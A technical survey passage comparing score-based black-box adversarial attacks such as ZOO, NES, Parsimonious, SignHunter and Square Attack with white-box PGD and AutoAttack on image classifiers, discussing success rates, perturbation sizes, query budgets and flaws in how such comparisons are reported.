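The ratio between the perturbation bounds that a score-based attack and PGD need depends on the success rate at which we compare them. PGD already succeeds on 99.5% of images at 0.01, the smallest bound at which Moon and colleagues ran it, so the data give only minimum ratios. Parsimonious reaches a success rate of 95.9% at 0.03, more than three times the bound PGD needs for that rate. NES needs more than five times PGD's bound to reach just 80.3%, and its true ratio is probably much larger.

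Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack can do well at one perturbation bound and poorly at others. A single success rate doesn't show this variation.

### ZOO and the Carlini–Wagner attack

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) presents the earliest score-based attack discussed here and compares its perturbation sizes with those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Because that attack is not PGD, the results do not measure the gap to PGD directly.

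The Carlini–Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack. For an untargeted attack on an image x, it looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( Z_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of Z_k(x′), 0 )

Here Zₖ is the network's output for class k before conversion to probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive while the correct class has the highest output and becomes zero once another class's output is at least as high. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack tries several values of c to find the smallest successful change.

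ZOO minimises the same expression as Carlini and Wagner's attack, but uses log probabilities in place of the raw outputs. For standard probability scores, the differences between classes are the same either way, so the two attacks have the same goal. They differ mainly in how they obtain the gradient. Carlini and Wagner's attack computes the whole gradient at once, while ZOO estimates it for 128 pixel values at a time, using two queries per value.

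The table gives success rates and average l2 sizes for the better of ZOO's two versions.

| Test | Carlini–Wagner | ZOO | Ratio of average sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100%, 1.481 | 100%, 1.496 | 1.01 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100%, 2.007 | 98.9%, 1.987 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%, 0.180 | 100%, 0.200 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100%, 0.380 | 96.8%, 0.399 | 1.05 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100%, 0.373 | 88.9%, 1.199 | 3.21 |

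On the small images, ZOO comes very close to the white-box attack, but it uses far too many queries to work within a limit of 10,000. Its settings allow up to 256,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 768,000 on MNIST for each value of c, and it tries up to nine values.

When Chen and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on ImageNet, ZOO's average perturbation was 3.2 times as long as the gradient-based attack's. ZOO could use up to 384,000 queries. To make the search manageable, Chen and colleagues searched only over a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels and enlarged it to the full image. They also fixed c at 10 because searching over c would have taken too long. The factor of 3.2 therefore reflects these shortcuts as well as the lack of gradients, and Chen and colleagues expected longer runs to raise the success rate and shrink the perturbations.

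### Why an average over successes misleads

In the targeted MNIST test, ZOO's average perturbation is slightly smaller than the white-box attack's. The average covers only successful attacks, so it leaves out the images on which ZOO failed, which are likely to be the hardest ones. The smaller average therefore doesn't show that ZOO finds smaller perturbations on the same images.

An attack can be worse on every image and still have a lower average perturbation size if the average includes only its successes. In a made-up example, attack A fools a model on ten images with perturbations of size 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, an average of 5.5. Attack B needs perturbations 20% larger on every image and fails when it would need more than 8. It therefore succeeds only on the six easiest images, with an average of 4.2.

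ZOO failed in about ten of its 900 targeted attacks on MNIST, and its average perturbation length omits those failures. If they had needed perturbations longer than about 3.75 on average, ZOO's average over all 900 would have been higher than the white-box attack's. One ImageNet failure suggests how large the omitted values can be. ZOO's untargeted attack could not fool Inception v3 on a picture of a bagel, so the average of 1.199 for the successes excludes that picture. Chen and colleagues later ran a much longer targeted attack on it, with a finer pattern and up to 20,000 iterations, and made the network label it "grand piano". The change had an l2 length of 3.43, almost three times the average for the successes. An untargeted attack might have needed a smaller change.

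A median over all images avoids the problem if it counts each failure as an infinitely large perturbation. In the made-up example, the medians are 5.5 for attack A and 6.6 for attack B, which gives the correct ratio of 1.2. The median is infinite when an attack fails on more than half of the images, but the curve still shows how often the attack succeeds at each bound.

### Dong and colleagues' benchmark

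Dong and colleagues ran white-box and score-based attacks on the same eight CIFAR-10 networks and measured the gaps in both success rate and perturbation size. They used 10,000 test images and the l-infinity norm. They included the basic iterative method (BIM) but left out PGD because the two usually give similar results. BIM takes the same steps as PGD but starts from the original image instead of a random point near it.

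The score-based attacks were NES, SPSA and NATTACK. NATTACK learns a bell-shaped probability distribution around the image so that random samples from it are likely to be adversarial. According to Dong and colleagues' appendix, BIM took 20 steps at each bound, NATTACK drew 100 samples per round, and NES and SPSA used 100 random directions per gradient estimate. Each estimate took 200 queries, so the budget of 20,000 queries allowed about 100 steps.

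The next table shows the median perturbation size for each attack, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network | BIM | NES | SPSA | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, undefended | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| DeepDefense | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0.030 | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.030 |
| TRADES | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| Convex | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
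| JPEG | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| RSE | 0.018 | 0.293 | 0.208 | 0.031 |
| ADP | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. DeepDefense penalizes the network during training for images that it would misclassify after a small perturbation, and Convex trains the network so that its robustness can be proved. JPEG compresses each image before an ordinary network classifies it. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions, and ADP combines three networks trained to make different mistakes.

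On the network adversarially trained with PGD, NES needs perturbations 1.6 times as large as BIM's, and SPSA needs perturbations 1.4 times as large. The ratios are similar on the TRADES and Convex networks. NATTACK needs perturbations the same size as BIM's on all three networks, so the size gap on these networks depends much more on which score-based attack is used than on the lack of gradients.

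We can calculate success rates at a bound of 8/255 for the same eight networks from the clean and robust accuracies that Dong and colleagues report. The last three columns give the gap to BIM in percentage points.

| Network | BIM success rate | NES gap | SPSA gap | NATTACK gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, undefended | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepDefense | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 44.7% | 19.7 | 14.7 | 0.3 |
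| TRADES | 33.1% | 11.7 | 9.5 | −1.2 |
| Convex | 48.3% | 14.6 | 8.1 | −1.8 |
| JPEG | 96.0% | −1.4 | −1.4 | −4.0 |
| RSE | 72.7% | 65.3 | 64.1 | 29.2 |
| ADP | 87.0% | −0.1 | −2.7 | −10.4 |

The undefended ResNet-56 shows why both measures are useful. All four attacks succeed on every image at 8/255, but the median perturbation for NES is about twice as large as for BIM. Dong and colleagues give only three decimal places, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3. The difference also matters little in practice. One step in an 8-bit image file is about 0.004, so NES's median change is about one step and BIM's is half a step, which the file can't store.

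The comparison between NATTACK and BIM also needs care, because BIM with only 20 steps at each bound is not the strongest white-box attack available. BIM left the network trained with PGD at 48.3% robust accuracy. AutoAttack later reduced Mądry's network, which had nearly the same clean accuracy, to 44.04%. On ADP at 8/255, BIM left 12.2% of images correctly classified and NATTACK left 2.4%, so BIM must have missed many adversarial examples.

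The largest size gap is on RSE, where NES needs perturbations 16 times as large as BIM's. Dong and colleagues think the random predictions make the gradient estimates of NES and SPSA useless. NES compares the scores of two nearly identical images, and random noise can easily hide the small difference between those scores. The white-box attacks averaged the gradient over the randomness. NATTACK does much better on RSE than the other two score-based attacks but still needs perturbations 1.7 times as large as BIM's.

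The result is the opposite for JPEG compression, where the score-based attacks needed much smaller perturbations than BIM. Compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, so BIM had to use an approximation. Rounding may also turn a tiny change in a pixel into a full rounding step, which would explain how changes below 0.0005 could fool the network.

### Curves against the number of queries

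Dong and colleagues also drew curves with the bound fixed at 8/255 and the number of queries increasing up to 20,000. These show how quickly an attack works. For example, two defences might both end at zero accuracy, but one might reach it after 10 steps of an attack and the other after 100. NATTACK was again the most effective score-based attack, and RSE again resisted NES and SPSA well.

The gap in perturbation size also depends on the query budget, so a size ratio for a score-based attack means little unless the budget is reported too.

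On ImageNet, the group tested eight more networks with 1,000 images. Against white-box attacks, the most robust network had adversarial training and extra layers that remove noise from its internal signals. Against score-based attacks, two defences that randomly change the input had the highest accuracy in most cases. The choice of best defence therefore depended on the type of attack used in the test.

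An l2 size is hard to interpret without knowing the image size and whether the perturbation's length was rescaled. For the l2 query curves on ImageNet, Dong and colleagues divided the length by the square root of the number of pixel values and set the bound at √0.001. On Inception v3 this is an unscaled l2 length of about 16.4, nearly 14 times ZOO's average on the same type of network.

The best defence can also change with the perturbation bound. Under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, TRADES was more accurate than the network trained with PGD at a bound of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15.

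### How close white-box attacks come to the smallest perturbation

A gap in perturbation size depends on the white-box attack as much as on the score-based one. If PGD regularly misses smaller successful perturbations, a score-based attack can match it and still be far from the smallest possible. *AttackBench* compares each white-box attack with the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each image.

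The score, called optimality, uses the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. If ε₀ is the smallest bound at which the combined best attack reduces accuracy to zero, then

optimality = ( ρ(0) · ε₀ − area for this attack ) / ( ρ(0) · ε₀ − area for the best attack )

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. The top line equals the average distance by which the attack beats ε₀, with failures counting as zero. In the made-up example above, ε₀ is 10. Attack A beats it by 4.5 on average and attack B by 3.48, so attack A scores 100% and attack B 77%. Unlike the average over successes, optimality ranks the two attacks correctly.

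Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. For the l-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, two versions of PGD with automatic step size scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. BIM scored 94.6%, ordinary PGD 93.2%, and the single-step FGSM 62.9%. These results support Dong and colleagues' use of BIM in place of PGD, and show that PGD with a binary search is a good measure of the smallest perturbation, though not the best one.

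For the l2 norm on CIFAR-10, PGD with automatic step size tied for first with DDN, a minimum-norm attack, at 92.9%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, ZOO's baseline, was not among the top five for this norm on either dataset. It normally runs for many more steps than the benchmark allows, so this result doesn't show how well it would do without the limit.

Results also depend on the implementation. On ImageNet with the l-infinity norm, one implementation of PGD with automatic step size scored 97%, while the original implementation scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two used different loss functions by default. A poor implementation of the white-box attack could easily make a score-based attack look equal to it.

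The benchmark includes only attacks that use gradients, so it has no optimality scores for Square Attack, NES or the other score-based attacks. Its "best attack" is only the best of those tested, so a new attack could lower every score.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several minimum-norm attacks and keeps the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. Its method chooses which attacks to include and how many forward and backward passes to give each one. With 4,000 passes in total, the l2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of 13 defended networks, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. The l-infinity combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on at most 10 of the 13.

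The researchers also tested how much AutoAttack's ranking of defences depends on the bound. When they used a bound other than the usual l2 bound on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places. On ImageNet with the l-infinity norm, all ten networks moved at least two places.

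## Tests on single adversarially trained networks

An adversarially trained network misclassifies many images only when the perturbation is close to the bound or exceeds it. Both kinds of attack therefore fail often, and an attack that chooses slightly worse perturbations fails on many more images. In 2019, three papers compared score-based attacks with PGD on such networks, and in two of them a score-based attack had the higher success rate.

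### How the network was trained

Two of the three papers attacked networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained. Ordinary training chooses the network's weights θ to make the average loss small. Their method makes the loss small on the worst image within the perturbation bound:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum. For each CIFAR-10 training image, it takes seven steps of size 2 within an l-infinity bound of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Training then updates the weights using the perturbed image instead of the original.

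The resulting network classifies 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. A 20-step PGD attack reduces its accuracy to 45.8%, a success rate of 47.5%. The network is not especially robust by current standards, since the RobustBench leaderboard lists a CIFAR-10 network that keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### A lead of eight images

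Moon and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's lab, using 1,000 correctly classified images and a perturbation bound of 8/255. PGD, with 20 steps of size 2/255, succeeded on 47.2% of the images. The score-based attacks could use up to 20,000 queries per image. Parsimonious succeeded on 48.0% (0.8 points more than PGD), Bandits on 38.6% (8.6 points less) and NES on 29.5% (17.7 points less). Dong and colleagues found that NES trailed PGD by 19.7 points on another PGD-trained network, with the same bound and query limit.

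Parsimonious succeeded on eight more images in 1,000 than PGD did. If both attacks used the same images, that lead would be convincing only if their outcomes differed on about a dozen images or fewer. They probably differed on more, because the attacks work so differently. Parsimonious roughly matched this PGD run, but the result doesn't establish that it is stronger.

Moon's group had other evidence that PGD was missing better perturbations. On 100 images, they compared the loss that PGD reached with the loss from a version of their own search without its query-saving shortcuts. The search usually reached a slightly higher loss. A higher loss shows that PGD had not found the highest-loss image within the bound, though it doesn't always mean another misclassified image.

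The small size of CIFAR-10 images also helps score-based attacks. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so 20,000 queries allow more than six per value. On ImageNet, the usual 10,000 queries allow about one for every 27 values. On CIFAR-10, the Parsimonious attack starts with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, then divides them into 2 by 2 blocks and finally single pixels. Testing every block once at all three sizes takes 4,032 queries. On ImageNet, the same number of tests would only get the search down to 8 by 8 blocks. A close match with PGD on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that score-based attacks would match it on robust networks for larger images.

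### A six-point lead over a weaker PGD

Meunier and colleagues found a much larger lead for Parsimonious. They trained their own CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, again with a bound of 8 levels, and attacked it on 1,000 images with up to 20,000 queries each.

| Attack | Success rate | Gap to PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 36.0% | – |
| Parsimonious | 42.0% | −6.0 |
| CMA-ES, best version | 40.2% | −4.2 |
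| Bandits, best version | 34.8% | 1.2 |

A lead of 60 images in 1,000 is too large to be due to chance. The most likely cause is a weak PGD attack. Its steps were half the size of those in Moon's test, so moving a pixel value from one limit to the other took 16 of the 20 steps. PGD therefore had little chance to reverse an early step in the wrong direction.

The other attacks' results support this explanation. Bandits was behind Parsimonious by a similar margin in both tests, 9.4 points in Moon's and 7.2 here, but PGD went from 0.8 points behind to 6 points behind.

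Alternatively, this network's gradients may be less useful to an attacker than those of Mądry's network. Running PGD with restarts and larger steps would have helped distinguish these explanations. The paper describes its 36% as the state of the art for white-box attacks, although three score-based runs in its own results did better.

### How the white-box baseline changes the result

A score-based attack that succeeds more often than one white-box attack can succeed less often than a stronger one. The next table compares two score-based results with increasingly strong white-box attacks on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network. The success rate for Parsimonious is Moon's result, and the others are calculated from the robust accuracies that Mądry's group and Croce and Hein report. The last two columns give the success-rate gap in percentage points.

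| Comparison attack | Success rate | Gap to Parsimonious, 20,000 queries | Gap to Square Attack, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 35.7% | −12.3 | −3.3 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 42.7% | −5.3 | 3.7 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 47.5% | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| PGD with automatic step size, 100 steps | 48.6% | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| The same, aimed at each wrong class in turn | 49.2% | 1.2 | 10.1 |
| AutoAttack | 49.5% | 1.5 | 10.4 |

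Parsimonious beats the 20-step attack by half a point and loses to the 100-step attack by about the same amount. Its gaps to the last four attacks are all within the sampling error of Moon's test, about 1.6 points for 1,000 images. Parsimonious with 20,000 queries therefore appears to tie with a good white-box attack on this network. Square Attack with 5,000 queries beats only the single-step attack.

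The papers may not all have attacked the same network. Mądry's lab released more than one CIFAR-10 network, and the papers describe the architecture slightly differently. The reported clean accuracies are close, at 87.3% and 87.14%. The results for 20-step PGD are also close, at 47.5% in the original paper and 47.2% in Moon's. Even a small difference between networks could matter, though, because the gaps between attacks are only about a percentage point.

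Taking more PGD steps doesn't necessarily make a weak baseline strong. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with seven step sizes. The loss levelled off after relatively few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and the extremely small steps didn't give better results.

Their version of PGD adjusts the step size while it runs:

1. The first steps are twice the perturbation bound, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. Each update also keeps part of the previous one, which gives the attack some momentum.
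2. In a run of 100 steps, the attack reviews its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and more often after that.
3. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since the last review and the step size did not change there.
4. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far and continues from there.

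The long first phase explores the allowed set, and the shorter steps that follow refine the best result. This method doesn't require choosing a step size, a choice that could otherwise determine the outcome of a close comparison such as Moon's.

On Mądry's network, AutoAttack's success rate is only about two percentage points higher than that of the 20-step PGD run from 2017. AutoAttack causes the network to misclassify 24 more of the 10,000 test images than its strongest component attack does alone. 20-step PGD was therefore a reasonable baseline on this network, though too weak to establish differences of less than a percentage point.

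### SignHunter on two formerly secret networks

Mądry's lab also trained a CIFAR-10 network and an MNIST network for public attack challenges, and at first kept their weights secret. Entrants had to make adversarial examples without seeing the weights, usually by attacking a similar network and hoping the examples would also fool the secret one. According to *cifar10 challenge* (2017) and *mnist challenge* (2017), the lab released both networks in late 2017 and then opened leaderboards for white-box attacks on them.

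In 2019, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked the released networks with SignHunter, which uses only the networks' output scores. They allowed up to 5,000 queries for each of the 10,000 test images and limited the perturbation to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The table shows the networks' accuracy after each attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Best transferred attack | 63.39% | 92.76% |
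| SignHunter | 47.16% | 91.47% |
| PGD with restarts | 45.71% | 89.71% |
| Best white-box attack by February 2019 | 44.71% | 88.56% |

SignHunter is 1.45 points behind PGD on CIFAR-10 and 1.76 behind on MNIST. With 10,000 images, these differences are less likely to be due to chance than Parsimonious's lead of eight images. The strongest white-box attack is a further point ahead of PGD on each network.

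The gaps in robust accuracy between SignHunter and PGD look similar on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but SignHunter came proportionally much closer to PGD on CIFAR-10. If the clean accuracies were about the same as those of the networks in Mądry's paper, SignHunter caused 97% as many errors as PGD on CIFAR-10 and 81% as many on MNIST. The MNIST network was so robust that PGD succeeded on only about 9% of images and SignHunter on about 7%.

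Whether PGD beats the score-based attack SignHunter on MNIST can depend on restarts. On the network in Mądry's paper, a single PGD run left 93.2% accuracy after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100 steps. With 20 restarts, PGD left 90.4% and 89.3%. SignHunter left 91.47% on the formerly secret network. If the two networks are about equally robust, SignHunter would beat both single runs but lose to both runs with restarts.

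SignHunter probably didn't make full use of its queries on MNIST. A pass over the image takes about 1,570 queries, so a budget of 5,000 allows three. During the first pass, every pixel is at one of its two limits. Later passes start from the result of the first and move each pixel by the same distance as before, so a pixel at the upper limit that moves down ends at its original value, halfway to the lower limit. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly saw the loss dip after each pass and suspected this was the reason. They suggested doubling the step size after the first pass but did not test it.

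On CIFAR-10, SignHunter cannot complete one full pass in 5,000 queries, and even a full pass is guaranteed only to match FGSM. It still reduced accuracy below the 56.1% measured under FGSM for the network in Mądry's paper. One likely reason is that SignHunter compares scores at the full perturbation bound, while FGSM relies on the slope at the original image, which may not predict those scores well.

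### Why Square Attack did worse with the same budget

SignHunter's result on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a success rate of about 46%, while Square Attack reached 39.1% with the same number of queries. This is surprising because Square Attack did better than SignHunter on undefended ImageNet networks.

The size of the squares may be part of the explanation. Croce and Hein stopped Square Attack after 5,000 queries but kept a schedule designed for 10,000. On images 32 pixels wide, the squares shrank from 29 pixels wide to 4, whereas a run of 10,000 queries would have shrunk them to 2. Parsimonious begins with 4-pixel blocks. Overlapping squares can create finer patterns, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference. The networks may also have differed.

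Results from Meunier's group suggest that fine patterns matter on robust networks. Their CMA-ES attack, which applies one value to each tile of the image, succeeded on 30.4% of images with 10 tiles along each side and on 40.2% with 20. The success rate of Bandits rose from 29.1% with 10 tiles along each side to 34.8% with 32, or one tile per pixel. Coarse patterns succeed on many images when the network is undefended, but here they miss a substantial share of the possible successes.

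### How success grows with the number of queries

As in the ImageNet tests, the median query counts from Moon's CIFAR-10 test give a second point on each attack's success curve. The table shows gaps relative to the 20-step PGD attack, in percentage points.

| Attack | Median queries | Success by then | Gap by then | Success at 20,000 queries | Gap at 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 356 | 24% | 23 | 48.0% | −0.8 |
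| Bandits | 459 | 19% | 28 | 38.6% | 8.6 |
| NES | 900 | 15% | 32 | 29.5% | 17.7 |

With a budget of 356 queries, Parsimonious would have trailed PGD by 23 points. The claim that it beat PGD therefore depends on both the large query budget and the choice of baseline.

Parsimonious and Bandits needed many more queries to fool the images on which NES failed. Parsimonious averaged 247 queries on images that NES also fooled and 1,261 across all its successes. If Parsimonious fooled every image that NES did, its remaining successes averaged about 2,900 queries, nearly twelve times the 247 average. The same calculation for Bandits gives an average of about 6,300 queries for its additional successes.

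Successful Parsimonious attacks took 1,261 queries on average, so at most 12.6% of them can have taken more than 10,000. Doubling the budget from 10,000 to 20,000 queries therefore raised the success rate by at most 6 percentage points for Parsimonious, and by at most 7 for Bandits and 8.5 for NES. The true increases could be much smaller, so Bandits and NES would probably need far more queries to reach PGD's success rate, if they reached it at all.

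By the same reasoning, Parsimonious must have succeeded on between 36% and 48% of images at 5,000 queries. Square Attack's 39.1% is within this range, so much of the 9-point difference between their published results could come from their query budgets, which were 20,000 for Parsimonious and 5,000 for Square Attack.

Some attacks level off below PGD's success rate. In Meunier's test, CMA-ES with 10 tiles per side reached a 30.4% success rate. Successful attacks averaged only 363 queries, so at most 2.2 points of that rate can have come after the first 5,000 of the 20,000 queries. The attack had run out of useful coarse patterns while still more than 5 points behind a weak PGD. Using 20 tiles raised the success rate by nearly 10 points, to 40.2%, but raised the median number of queries from 156 to 740. With 32 tiles, the success rate was unchanged and the median rose to 1,191. A finer search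 is therefore better only when the query budget is large, and only up to a point.

Adversarial training has a surprisingly small effect on the median query count. Parsimonious has a median of 356 on Mądry's network, compared with 237 on the undefended Inception v3 at a bound of 0.05. The median covers only successful attacks, so it leaves out more than half of the images on the robust network. SignHunter's results on MNIST show why query counts need to be reported with success rates. With a bound of 0.3 on both networks, it fooled the undefended one on every image, using about 12 queries on average. On the adversarially trained network, it averaged 233 queries, but about 93% of the attacks failed.

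### Why ensemble adversarial training did not help

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also attacked an ImageNet network trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data. The method aims to protect against attackers who make examples on a substitute network and transfer them to the target.

The test of SignHunter used 10,000 images and a perturbation bound of 0.0625, or about 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The network misclassified 26.73% of the unaltered images. Its error rate was 40.61% after 20 queries and 90.75% after 1,000. Among the images the network initially classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 19% after 20 queries and 87% after 1,000. The strongest transferred attack in the earlier evaluation of this network produced an error rate of 33.4%.

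The training failed to stop SignHunter because it did not target the network's own weaknesses. In Mądry's method, PGD attacks the current version of the network throughout training, so when the network learns to resist one perturbation, the next PGD run searches for another that still works. Examples made on other networks don't change as the network learns, so it can learn to classify all of them correctly while other, equally small perturbations still fool it. A transferred attack is likely to miss those perturbations too, but an attacker who can query the network can find them.

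Training on too narrow a set of adversarial examples causes a similar problem, even when the examples are generated from the network being trained. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on single-step FGSM examples with a large perturbation bound learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD. They also noted that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained with ensemble adversarial training.

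SignHunter's test on the ImageNet network did not include white-box PGD, so it does not give an exact gap in success rate. PGD could have led by at most about 13 percentage points after SignHunter's first 1,000 queries.

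## AutoAttack and RobustBench: results across many defended models

The gaps measured on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network may not be typical of adversarially trained networks. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack's four attacks on dozens of defended networks, using the same settings each time, and reported each network's accuracy under each attack separately. Three of the attacks use gradients and the fourth, Square Attack, is score-based, so the results give a success-rate gap for every network.

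### How the four attacks work

Two of the attacks are versions of APGD (Auto-PGD), which is Croce and Hein's name for their PGD with an automatic step size. Each update carries over a quarter of the previous move:

u = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (u − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

Here η is the step size, which the attack halves when progress stalls. It can do this at eight points in a run of 100 steps, so with a perturbation bound of 8/255, the step can shrink from 16 pixel levels to 1/16 of a level.

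The two versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the image is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) · ∇Z_y + Σ over k ≠ y of pₖ · ∇Zₖ

where Zₖ is the network's raw output for class k and pₖ is the corresponding probability. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pₖ is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. An l-infinity attack needs only the signs, so a tiny gradient would still be usable, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by 1,000 changes none of its answers, yet it turns a lead of 0.2 into a lead of 200. The other class's probability is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small for the number format that networks normally use.

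The other version of APGD avoids this problem with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. Logits are the raw outputs. If Z₍₁₎ is the largest output and Z₍₃₎ the third largest, then

DLR(x, y) = −( Z_y − max over k ≠ y of Zₖ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

If the correct class has an output of 10 and the next two classes have 7 and 4, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all the outputs by 1,000 or adding the same number to each leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive once it is wrong. Because of the denominator, the attack favours images on which the second class's output moves close to the first's and well above the third's.

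AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes towards one chosen wrong class t:

−( Z_y − Z_t ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2 )

The denominator has to change because the original ratio would stay at −1 whenever t ranked third. The attack makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

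FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the bound. It uses gradients to approximate the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image. It also makes nine runs of 100 steps, so the three white-box attacks take a total of up to 1,900 steps per image. Square Attack runs once, with 5,000 queries.

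An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly after all four attacks. Robust accuracy under the ensemble is therefore at most the lowest accuracy under any single attack.

### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein evaluated 49 deterministic networks, which always give the same answer to the same image. The networks' designers had trained 43 to resist l-infinity perturbations and six to resist l2 perturbations. Croce and Hein used the original networks where they could get them and retrained the rest from the published code. They attacked the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

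In all but one case, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the defence's own paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. In the exception, it was 0.03 points higher than the paper's figure, which came from a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for three CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network. Carmon's network was trained with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, and the ImageNet network is an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from Mądry's lab. The perturbation bound is 8/255, or almost exactly that, on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

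| Network | Clean | Square Attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's | 87.14 | 53.10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 44.04 |
| Carmon's | 89.69 | 66.63 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 59.53 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 59.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 53.08 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 63.4 | 46.8 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 27.6 |

The success rates of cross-entropy APGD and Square Attack differ by 9.6 percentage points on Mądry's network, 5.5 on Carmon's, 4.9 on the TRADES network and 24.9 on the ImageNet network.

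### The gap on 28 CIFAR-10 networks

Croce and Hein's main results include 28 CIFAR-10 networks with a bound of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. Cross-entropy APGD works well on some of these networks, but on others it misses a large share of the adversarial examples that the ensemble finds, so the two groups need separate summaries.

A simple way to divide the networks is by whether cross-entropy APGD came within 5 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy. Any cut-off between 4.2 and 7.8 points would give the same groups, because no network falls in that range. Sixteen networks meet this criterion and keep a substantial part of their accuracy. Most of them come from adversarial training or a variant of it, though a few use other methods to smooth the loss. On 11 other networks, cross-entropy APGD left accuracy more than 5 points higher than AutoAttack did. The remaining network belongs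 in neither group because it has almost no robustness: cross-entropy APGD cut its accuracy to 2.06%, while Square Attack left 71.43%.

The next table gives the median success-rate gap for each group, with the range in brackets.

| Group | Networks | Gap to APGD, cross-entropy | Gap to APGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy APGD works | 16 | 7.3 (4.9 to 10.2) | 10.7 (7.5 to 12.1) |
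| Cross-entropy APGD fails | 11 | −5.0 (−57.4 to 28.9) | 27.7 (−15.0 to 39.9) |

In the first group, Square Attack trails on every network, and with 10,000 test images, the gaps are too large to be due to chance. Mądry's network has one of the larger gaps to cross-entropy APGD, so its result slightly overstates how far Square Attack usually trails.

The ratio between the two attacks' success rates varies less than the gap between them across these 16 networks. Square Attack fooled 76% to 86% as many images as cross-entropy APGD, with a median of 82%. The gap therefore tends to be smaller when both attacks fool fewer images. This is the main reason the six most robust networks, which keep more than 52% accuracy under AutoAttack, have the six smallest gaps.

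These gaps would be much the same with ordinary PGD. Croce and Hein also ran PGD with a fixed step of a quarter of the bound, 100 steps and five restarts. Accuracy under this attack was within 0.6 points of accuracy under the single APGD run on 15 of the 16 networks, and 1.9 points higher on the other. A larger query budget or a different score-based attack might narrow the gap more than switching to ordinary PGD would. With the same 5,000 queries, SignHunter did better than Square Attack on what was probably a very similar network.

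In the second group, Square Attack beat cross-entropy APGD on seven of the 11 networks but beat the targeted DLR version on only one. Most of the negative gaps therefore come from a white-box attack that used the wrong loss, and are weak evidence of how well a score-based attack compares with a good white-box attack.

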